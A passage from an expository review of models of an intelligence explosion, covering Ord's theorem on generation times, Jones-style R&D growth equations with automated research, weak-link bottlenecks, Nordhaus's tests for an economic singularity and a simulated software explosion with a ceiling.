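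$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

If every trip around the feedback loop takes the same time, $A$ stays finite at every date, however steeply $f$ rises, because only finitely many trips end by then and each adds a finite amount. With $f(A) = A^2$, one time unit per trip and a start at 1, the first five trips bring $A$ to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and after the tenth it has 209 digits. The continuous equation $dA/dt = A^2$ reaches infinity at $t = 1$, when the stepped version has just reached 2.

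A singularity therefore requires the generation time, the length of one trip, to shrink. If $T_n$ is the generation time of the $n$th trip and $\Delta A_n$ is the amount it adds, his theorem is:

$$A \text{ has a singularity if and only if } \sum T_n \text{ is finite and } \sum \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The proof has three cases. If the generation times sum to infinity, only finitely many trips end before any given date, and their finite gains have a finite sum. If the gains have a finite sum, $A$ never exceeds its starting level plus that sum, however many trips there are. If the times have a finite sum but the gains do not, infinitely many trips end by a fixed date, and $A$ exceeds every level by then.

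The theorem does for a loop with steps what the integral test does for smooth growth. In a smooth equation, a larger gain and a shorter wait are interchangeable because both make the curve steeper, but this isn't true in a loop with steps. The gain per trip doesn't have to grow, and may even shrink, provided that the gains still add up to infinity. The generation time, however, has to fall towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite.

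Ord illustrates how sharp the division is with two loops. In one, the generation time falls as $1/n$ and each trip multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. In the other, the generation time falls as $1/n^{1.01}$ and the $n$th trip adds $1/n$ to $A$. Only the second has a singularity. But if both start at $A = 1$, then after four trips, or about 2.1 units of time, $A$ has 620 digits in the first loop and is only 3.1 in the second, whose singularity is still more than 98 units away. The first loop would therefore be more worrying to anyone who feared rapid growth, although it is the milder one under the theorem's classification.

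### Putting a floor under the intervals

If no doubling in Ord's version of Solomonoff's model can take less than three months, the first four intervals are still 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and computers are 16 times as fast after 3.75 years. The fifth doubling takes three months instead of six weeks, and so does every later one, so speed grows sixteenfold each year. After four years, when the model without the limit reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After ten years they are more than 500 million times as fast.

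Growth is still unbounded, so the floor is a speed limit and not a ceiling. The next table shows how much its length matters.

| Shortest possible interval | Eventual growth | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2-fold a year | 11 years | 21 years |
| Three months | 16-fold a year | 5.25 years | 7.75 years |
| One month | 4,096-fold a year | 4.29 years | 5.13 years |
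| One day | one doubling a day | 4.00 years | 4.02 years |
| None | infinite at 4 years | 4.00 years | 4.00 years |

If each successor takes at least a year to build, a thousandfold increase in speed takes nearly three times as long to reach as it would with no minimum. A minimum of one day makes no difference over that range, because build times are still longer than a day. Few people would dispute that some minimum exists, since signals take time to cross a chip. The forecast depends on whether that minimum is closer to a year or to a day.

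Growth becomes exponential in this example because each trip still yields one doubling. It would be linear if each trip added a fixed amount, and it would keep accelerating if each trip yielded more doublings than the last. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a fixed delay to a standard equation for research in which AI does all the work. They prove that any delay, however short, prevents a singularity. But growth is still double exponential if doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. The total number of efficiency doublings is then eventually multiplied in each delay period by $r$, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. With their illustrative value of 1.39 for $r$ and a delay of three months, that total would nearly quadruple every year. A minimum generation time therefore caps the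 percentage growth rate only if the gains per trip also stop rising.

Ord finds a constant percentage gain per trip quite plausible, and on that assumption he expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases:

- People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
- AI takes over more of the work, and the generation time falls towards machine speeds. The growth rate rises, so this phase is superexponential.
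- The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster.
- AI approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

Growth stops accelerating once the generation time reaches its floor, and later stops altogether at the ceiling. A superexponential curve fitted to the second phase would become inaccurate before that phase ended, because the growth rate rises more slowly as the generation time nears its floor. Ord adds that AI progress could be dangerous without any of these changes in the shape of the growth curve. If automation only made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

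### Slow loops and fast ones

Ord has not measured the floor. He bases his argument for one on the different loops through which AI can improve AI, which take from seconds to decades. He gives the shortest and longest lengths, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates most of those in between.

| What AI improves | What has to happen before the gain feeds back | Approximate time |
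|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, the software through which a model plans and uses tools | Rewrite the code around an existing model | Seconds upwards |
| Post-training, such as fine-tuning | Adjust and test an existing model | A day in some cases |
| Training methods | Train a new model | Three months |
| Chip technology | Adapt factories and print a large stock of new chips | Many months |
| Chip production | Build new factories | Years |
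| Chip-making tools | Develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | Decades |

Ord thinks the fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains will soon run out unless the slower loops also make progress. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may improve somewhat, but its underlying model stays the same. In terms of the theorem, the gains from such a loop have a finite sum.

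Combining fast and slow loops doesn't avoid this. Suppose better scaffolds can make any given model at most ten times as useful. However often developers redesign the scaffold between two training runs, the total gain is then at most tenfold, and growth over many runs depends on how quickly they can train new models. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that selected post-training techniques have the same effect as a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a gain of that size amounts to between eight and eighteen months of progress.

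Davidson and his co-authors are more optimistic than Ord about shortening the slow loops. They expect developers to automate the fastest loops first and use the resulting AI to speed up the rest, for example by finding quicker ways to build factories. They also think the slowest steps, such as basic materials science, contribute little to progress, so overall progress need not wait for them. They suggest that effective compute could double every day or so at a theoretical top speed, about 100 times the recent pace.

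Their support for this figure is thin, and they present it as reasoning about limits, not as a forecast. For software, they point out that developers can test some post-training techniques within a day, but they expect those techniques to reach diminishing returns, after which training time would again limit the pace of progress. For chip production, they use the example of fruit flies, a pair of which can become about 200 adults in eight days. This shows that matter can organise itself into new brains very quickly. However, a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and they accept that chips flexible enough to do so might take longer to make.

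Training runs are the hardest case to judge. They currently take three months but could be shorter, since a smaller model takes less time to train on the same chips. Developers could use efficiency gains to shorten runs, though each new model would then be less capable than if they had kept the runs long. Going from three months to one day would require shortening training about ninetyfold. Ord expects training time to stop falling at some finite limit, but neither he nor Davidson's group estimates that limit.

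The feedback loop in Solomonoff's model depends on making new chips, which involves some of the slowest steps in the table. Davidson and colleagues say that factories can start printing a new design within weeks. But based on how fast Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled, they estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. If each doubling takes at least a year, a thousandfold gain in the simplified model takes 11 years instead of four. The later software models avoid this lag by holding the stock of chips fixed, which leaves training runs as their main delay.

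### Why measurements cannot settle the matter

As with the integral test, past values cannot show whether the generation times have a finite sum. Generation times that fall as $1/n$ rule out a singularity, but times that fall as $1/n^{1.01}$ permit one, even though they are only 2 per cent shorter at the tenth generation and 5 per cent shorter at the hundredth. No AI developer could measure its generation time that precisely, and a hundred generations of three months each would take 25 years.

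Ord draws the same conclusion about measurements of returns. If a 1 per cent rise in AI capability raises the speed of progress by more than 1 per cent over some range, he counts this as limited evidence for an explosion, and a rise of less than 1 per cent as limited evidence against one. The evidence is limited because weak growth over one range can be offset by stronger growth over another. Either measurement would settle the question only under a strong assumption about the form of the equation.

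Detecting acceleration takes time even when its mathematical form is known. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the starting rate. The observer has to decide whether that rate stays constant or rises by a known factor with each improvement. If each improvement adds 10 per cent to capability and the feedback exponent is 1.39, their formula implies that the observer needs about 29 improvements to keep the chance of mistaking either case for the other to 5 per cent. By then, capability has risen about sixteenfold. Real observers have to guess at the improvements from papers, experiments and model releases.

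Forecasters often quote doubling times, but these don't show the generation time, which is how long each trip round the loop takes. A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If the gains per trip keep growing, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays at three months, and no singularity follows. Ord therefore suggests that regulators require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the initial training of models and for later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A fall from three months to one month would be easy to see in such reports. In the simplified Solomonoff model, a minimum generation time of one month instead of three brings the millionfold gain forward by more than two and a half years.

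## Economic growth models with automated research

Solomonoff and Moravec simply assumed how strongly better machines speed up research. Growth economists derive that strength from two properties of research: how much each extra researcher adds, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Charles Jones put both into one equation in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = d\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

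Here $A$ is the stock of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $d$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, usually between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if $\lambda = 1$, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if $\lambda = 0.5$, because some researchers make the same discoveries. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

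Earlier models set $\beta$ to zero, which implied that a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and that more researchers would raise that rate. Jones objected that the number of researchers had multiplied since 1950 while productivity growth had not risen, and concluded that $\beta$ must be positive.

With a fixed number of researchers, the feedback exponent is $1-\beta$, which is below 1. Growth is therefore slower than exponential, and each doubling of $A$ takes $2^\beta$ times as long as the one before. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 3$ from earlier research. With those values, each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before, and technology grows only as the cube root of time. Exponential growth then requires ever more researchers. If their number grows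 at a rate $n$, technology eventually grows at $\lambda n/\beta$, or $n/3$ with these values.

Jones's equation has no singularity because the number of researchers is set outside it. In Kremer's model of population, better technology supported more people, who then produced more ideas. AI could restore that link between better technology and more producers of ideas.

### AI as research labour

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the software and $C$ the amount of computing power, and let the supply of research labour be $L = CA$. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then has the same effect as 1 per cent more researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

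$$\frac{dA}{dt} = d\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With computing power fixed, the feedback exponent is $p = 1+\lambda-\beta$. Better software adds research labour, which raises $p$ by $\lambda$, but improving the software uses up the easier ideas, which lowers $p$ by $\beta$. The model has a singularity if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $p$ with a fixed human staff | $p$ with AI researchers | Growth with AI researchers |
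|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | infinite at a finite date |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | exponential |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | as the square of time |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 | as the square root of time |

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research, $r$. When research effort grows steadily, $A$ doubles $r$ times for each doubling of cumulative effort. A singularity therefore requires $r$ above 1, and forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend heavily on estimates of $r$.

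Automation can greatly speed up growth even when $r$ is below 1. If computing power grows at a rate $n$, software efficiency eventually grows at $rn/(1-r)$, which is $4n$ when $r = 0.8$. If a human research staff grew at the same rate $n$ instead, software efficiency would grow at only $0.8n$, so automation makes software growth five times as fast without causing a singularity.

The value $\beta = 3$ does not rule out an explosion in the wider economy, because $\beta$ depends on what $A$ measures. For Jones and Tonetti, $A$ is an abstract stock of ideas. In one of their calibrations, machine productivity rises as the power 4.13 of that stock, so a 1 per cent increase in ideas raises machine productivity by about 4 per cent. If machines did all the work, including research, and the stock of machines were fixed, the condition for a singularity would be $4.13\lambda > \beta$, which Jones and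 Tonetti's values satisfy.

### Loops that explode only in combination

So far, the amount of computing power has been independent of progress in software. In an economy, higher output also pays for more machines, which adds a second loop. Aghion and colleagues study both loops together. A simple version of their model is

$$Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = K^{a}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $Y$ is output and $K$ is capital, including machines. Machines do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks in production and a share $a$ of those in research, while the number of people in each stays fixed. Over the long run capital keeps pace with output, which makes $K$ proportional to $A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. Substituting this into the research equation gives a feedback exponent of

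$$p = 1+\frac{a}{1-\alpha}-\beta$$

A singularity therefore requires $a/(1-\alpha)$ to exceed $\beta$. If machines do half of the tasks in both production and research, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then $p$ is 1.5, so a singularity in this model does not require full automation of either. But if $\beta$ is 3, machines would have to do more than two-thirds of production even if they did all the research.

If machines do all of production, growth can explode even without automated research, because machines build more machines. If technology improves at a steady rate, the result is a Type I explosion, in which output stays finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of such models that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

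*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many research sectors. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive, and higher output can finance more research in all of them. The strengths of these links form a matrix, and growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which each pass through the feedback loops eventually multiplies a gain.

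To see how this works, suppose that a 1 per cent increase in AI labour leads to a 0.8 per cent improvement in software. Suppose it also earns enough revenue to buy 0.3 per cent more computing power. The increase in AI labour can come from better software ($s$) or more computing power ($c$). After one trip round the loops, the new gains are

$$\begin{pmatrix}s'\\c'\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.8\\0.3 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s\\c\end{pmatrix}$$

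With only the software loop, a 1 per cent gain leads to a further 0.8 per cent, then 0.64 per cent and so on, adding up to 5 per cent. With only the revenue loop, the gains shrink faster and add up to 1.4 per cent. When both loops operate, a 1 per cent gain in AI labour leads to another 1.1 per cent, then 1.21 and 1.33. Growth explodes because the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, which is above 1, although neither loop is strong enough to cause this alone.

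The same can happen when two technologies improve only each other. If 1 per cent better software leads to 0.6 per cent better chips, and 1 per cent better chips lead to 2 per cent better software, then a 1 per cent gain in software leads, through better chips, to a 1.2 per cent gain in software.

Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. A small contribution from other sectors can push growth past the threshold when the software loop is already close to it. In the two-loop example, any revenue link above 0.2 is enough. The six-year figure is conditional on full automation of software research and is not a forecast of when that will happen.

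*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research group Forethought, gives a 50 per cent chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress. It gives 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, and considers acceleration more likely still when all three loops operate. These figures are rough judgments. They rank the loops in the opposite order to their speed, since software can improve within months while new chip factories take years to build. An economy could therefore meet the eigenvalue condition mainly through its slowest loop. The two-loop example ignores this delay and assumes that revenue turns into working chips at once.

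### Tasks that stay human

In the model of Aghion and colleagues above, enough capital can make up for any shortage of workers. Whether this is realistic depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another and is exactly 1 in that model. If the elasticity is below 1, every input is essential, and even an infinite amount of one input leaves output finite.

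Consider an automated input $X$ and human labour $L$, combined with an elasticity of one half:

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/X+0.5/L}$$

With $L = 1$ and $X = 1$, output is 1. Output rises to 1.33 when $X$ is 2, 1.82 when $X$ is 10, and 1.98 when $X$ is 100, and it approaches 2 as $X$ goes to infinity. This ceiling follows from the structure of the model, without a term that forces growth to stop. It equals $L$ divided by the weight on $L$, so its height depends on the values the modeller chooses. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the ceiling would be 10.

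Technology can keep growing even when research labour has a ceiling. If $Y$ replaces $L$ in Jones's equation and $X$ rises in proportion to $A$, research labour can at most double. The feedback exponent eventually falls back to $1-\beta$, its value with human researchers alone, and $A$ continues to grow without bound but more slowly than exponentially.

Early data from such a process could look like the approach to a singularity. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the exponent starts at 1.1 when $X = 1$, and growth accelerates. The acceleration ends when $X$ reaches only 1.5, because AI labour then adds too little to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

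Benjamin Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to individual research fields, from cancer treatment to software design. In his model, the benefit from AI depends on what share of a field's research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. An AI system that is vastly better than people at a few tasks may therefore speed up a field less than a mediocre one that can do almost all of them.

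Jones and Tonetti call hard-to-replace tasks "weak links". They use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At that value, if software, which makes up about 2 per cent of US output, became infinitely productive, total output would rise by less than 1 per cent. If machines became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of output, total output would rise by just under a fifth.

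The second result is sensitive to the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The result also assumes that output from all other tasks stays the same. If the displaced workers could do the remaining human jobs equally well, output would rise by almost half even at 0.3.

The essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates weak links with computers. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but someone has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one, such as the financial system.

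### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might proceed over time. Machines take over a task when they can do it more cheaply than people. More automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines further. The outcome depends on the last few tasks:

- If machines eventually learn to do everything, income per person becomes infinite at a finite date.
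- If 3 per cent of tasks stay human for ever, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.
- In the baseline case, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

They run the model twice, once with machines improving at the historical rate for US private business as a whole and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer sector. The table shows the baseline results.

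| | Private business | Computer sector |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines at a task, relative to people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Eventual outcome | growth of 19% a year | infinite income around 2060 |

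In the private business case, the effect is small for decades. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

The eventual outcome depends on a measure of total feedback that Jones and Tonetti call $\Phi$. It is the percentage growth in income per person that each 1 per cent of growth in total output can sustain, through new ideas, more automation and more investment:

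$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\left(\theta_\ell+\frac{s}{1-s}\theta_k\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms measure how strongly ideas improve people ($\theta_\ell = 0.5$) and machines ($\theta_k = 4.13$ or 9.96), and $s$ is the share of income that eventually goes to capital. Growth explodes if $\Phi$ is above 1. The value of $\Phi$ is 0.95 in the private business case and 2.06 in the computer case.

A value of 0.95 is so close to the threshold of 1 that raising the long-run capital share from 36 to 38 per cent would push $\Phi$ above it, and the model would then predict an explosion instead of eventual growth of 19 per cent. Capital's actual share in 2023 was 42 per cent. As with $p$ in the simple power law, such a change affects the distant future far more than the next few decades. The 19 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that population grows by 1 per cent a year for ever. With a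 constant population, the model's long-run growth rate would be zero.

In the computer case, a power law with an exponent of 2.06 and the same initial growth would reach infinity after about 23 years. The simulation takes about 40 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links. However, growth in this case starts at 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual US rate, so the model overstates current growth.

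Jones and Tonetti's evidence on past automation is weaker than the table's precise figures suggest. No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines had started to do them. By this count, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They call the method "heroic". When they halve the estimated pace of automation, the yearly advantage of machines over people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1, which removes most of the support for the private business calibration.

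This explosion takes 40 years, while the one in the model of Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors takes six. Weak links alone do not explain the difference. Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti find that growth can explode once machines have taken over the last weak links. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly tasks are automated. If machines took over a constant 4 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, people would still do half of today's tasks after 17 years, although the rate rises in the simulation. The six-year result assumes that software research is fully automated from the start.

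In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor thinks even the computer case underestimates growth. The piece quotes that case's growth rate in 2040 as 13 per cent, apparently from a later version of the paper. Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30 per cent by then.

### Nordhaus's search for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that the US economy was heading for explosive growth. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, production shifts towards information capital as it improves, and growth accelerates. With an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

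This is another Type I explosion. For practical purposes, Nordhaus defined the singularity as the moment when annual growth passes 20 per cent. He then tested six predictions that should hold if the economy were approaching it.

| What the model predicts | What US data showed | Nordhaus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Estimates close to 1 | Ambiguous |
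| Productivity growth rises | A peak in the 1950s and only 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | A rise, though computers' share had recently fallen | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
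| Poor measurement hides rapid growth, which shows up outside the IT industries | No broad acceleration there | Negative |

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards fast-improving products. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, the share going to those with the fastest price declines had fallen slightly, which reduced overall consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He concluded that the singularity was "not near".

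Nordhaus's verdict was reasonable for data that ended around 2015, but the weak-link models cast doubt on two of his tests as warnings of explosive growth. In those models, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is not fixed. When machines become cheap enough, firms give them more tasks, so capital can replace labour more easily than past data suggest. Growth can also explode without a rise in capital's share of income. Nordhaus expected 20 per cent growth when that share reached about 80 per cent, but in the baseline computer case of Jones and Tonetti, growth explodes while the share stays at about 37 per cent.

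Rising productivity growth is a more reliable sign of acceleration, but it does not show the long-run outcome. In the private business simulation, three economies follow indistinguishable paths for the next 75 years, even though one is heading for infinite income, another for growth of 19 per cent a year and the third for growth of 0.5 per cent.

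## A simulated software intelligence explosion with a ceiling

Jones's equation does not show whether the returns to research, $r$, are above the threshold of 1 for AI software, or how long they could stay there. Two Forethought papers address these questions for a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps AI progress accelerating while the stock of chips stays fixed. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates $r$ from historical data. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates such an explosion, assuming that $r$ falls to zero as software approaches a ceiling.

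### Why the threshold is 1

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy model. AI researchers write papers that make AI more efficient, so the same chips can run more researchers. At the start, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and doubling efficiency takes two papers. The first doubling therefore takes two months, after which the chips can run two researchers.

Suppose the second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Each later doubling also takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, so efficiency becomes infinite eight months from the start. If the second doubling takes six papers instead, it lasts three months, and the third, at 18 papers, lasts four and a half. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but growth accelerates in the first because the number of researchers doubles each time while the number of papers needed less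 than doubles.

Each doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last, which is twice as much at $r = 1$. If the first doubling takes a month and $r$ is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If $r$ is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with this slowdown, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months, a gain that Eth and Davidson compare to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware together.

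### Historical estimates of r

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI takes over the work. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected the following estimates, the first five from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
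| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Computer hardware | about 7 |

The computer vision estimate has the best data. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its 90 per cent range for $r$ is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by 7 per cent growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

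Eth and Davidson raise these estimates for two reasons, each worth up to a factor of two. Gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds multiply the gains from better training, and better software also gives AI new abilities, which efficiency figures don't measure. This gives a range of 1 to 4, which they then lower to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips grew throughout the historical period and may have produced some of the gains by allowing more and larger experiments. The final range spans the threshold, and the adjustments from 1.4 to that range rest mostly on judgement.

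Other adjustments can push $r$ below 1. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, giving computing power two-thirds of the weight in research cuts the effective returns about threefold, to less than 1.

### How the simulation arrives at 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start with the computer vision estimate and change it in five steps. They count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

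| Step | $r$ after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 | Data |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompting add further gains | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Larger hardware no longer opens up new algorithms to discover | 1.7 | Comparison of two data sets |
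| Research before full automation uses up easier ideas | 1.2 | Calculation from the assumed ceiling |

The fifth row uses OpenAI's estimate that efficiency at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months. Epoch's estimate was nine months, so Davidson and Houlden multiply $r$ by 9/16.

Each adjustment multiplies the estimate, so an error in any one of them changes the final value by the same proportion. Without the second row, which converts better abilities into extra copies, the final value would be 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. As a check, Davidson and Houlden counted only gains in the efficiency of running AI and got a value between 1 and 2, which they considered consistent with 1.2. But this check omits the last three rows, which together reduce the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. The same reduction would lower the efficiency-only value to between 0.3 and 0.6.

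They draw $r$ from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. About 58 per cent of that distribution is above 1. Their estimate of about 60 per cent for the probability that software progress will accelerate after automation therefore follows directly from the range they chose for $r$.

### The speed-up and the ceiling

The simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much research labour, but chips for experiments stay scarce, so progress speeds up by much less. In one survey, five AI researchers' answers implied a tenfold speed-up in software progress when they were asked about it directly, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. The simulation's own equation gives a 15-fold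 speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy gains.

The simulation assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. Epoch's measurements suggest a doubling time of eight or nine months for training efficiency. Allowing for improvements made to models after training shortens this to six months, and it is then cut to three because more capable models count for more than extra copies. With the eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 11.4 days.

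The ceiling is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes $10^{28}$ arithmetic operations, whereas a person's brain performs about $10^{24}$ in 30 years of learning. Software could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient before it learns as efficiently as a person. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to 1 million times.

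They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. Research on language models suggests training on about 20 pieces of data per parameter, or adjustable connection. A brain has perhaps $10^{14}$ connections but takes in only about $10^9$ pieces of data in 30 years, so more data might make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Better-chosen data might add a factor of 3 to 300, and removing biological constraints such as slow nerve signals might add a factor of 3 to 100. With smaller gains from better learning algorithms and coordination, the total is between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap.

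The ceiling is therefore 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate, with a median of 11. Epoch's data contain no comparable gain. The largest rise in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. They call the distance to the ceiling "a massive remaining uncertainty". The main argument for a distant ceiling is that human intelligence is unlikely to be near the maximum. Eth and Davidson argue that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

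### The rule for slowing down

Davidson and Houlden extend Jones's equation by giving human or AI labour a weight $\alpha$ and computing power for experiments the remaining weight. With computing power fixed, software $S$ follows

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{1+\lambda\alpha-\beta}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

Their central values are $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$, though they know of no good evidence for the value of $\lambda$. These values give a feedback exponent of 1.05, just above the threshold for a singularity.

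The simulation advances one doubling at a time. If a doubling takes $T$ days, the next one takes

$$T \times 2^{\lambda\alpha(1/r-1)}$$

days, so doublings get shorter while $r$ is above 1 and longer once it is below. After each doubling, $r$ falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Halfway to the ceiling, measured in doublings, $r$ has fallen to half its starting value.

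This rule slows growth much earlier than the usual factor $1 - A/K$ does. Davidson and Houlden have no evidence for a steady decline in returns. They say returns could worsen much sooner, or stay near their starting value until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

### One run with the central values

Under the stated conversion, 11 years of progress is 44 doublings, so $r$ falls by about 0.027 with each doubling. The first nine doublings take 11.4, 11.0, 10.7, 10.4, 10.2, 10.0, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.8 days. After the eighth, software is 256 times as good as at the start and $r$ has fallen below 1. The table compares this run with one in which $r$ stays at 1.2.

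| Doubling | $r$ at its start | Length in days | Days since the start | Days since the start if $r$ stays at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 11 | 11 |
| 4th | 1.12 | 10.4 | 44 | 43 |
| 8th | 1.01 | 9.8 | 83 | 81 |
| 9th | **0.98** | 9.8 | 93 | 90 |
| 12th | 0.90 | 10.1 | 123 | 114 |
| 16th | 0.79 | 11.6 | 167 | 143 |
| 20th | 0.68 | 15.3 | 221 | 168 |
| 26th | 0.52 | 34 | 366 | 199 |
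| 30th | 0.41 | 85 | 608 | 217 |
| 34th | 0.30 | 361 | 1,480 | 232 |
| Infinitely many | | | never | 335 |

With constant $r$, software becomes infinite after 11 months. With the ceiling, it has doubled 25 times by then. The two runs reach the eighth doubling only two days apart. Software never reaches the ceiling in practice, because the 34th doubling takes almost a year and the 44th would take about 600,000 years.

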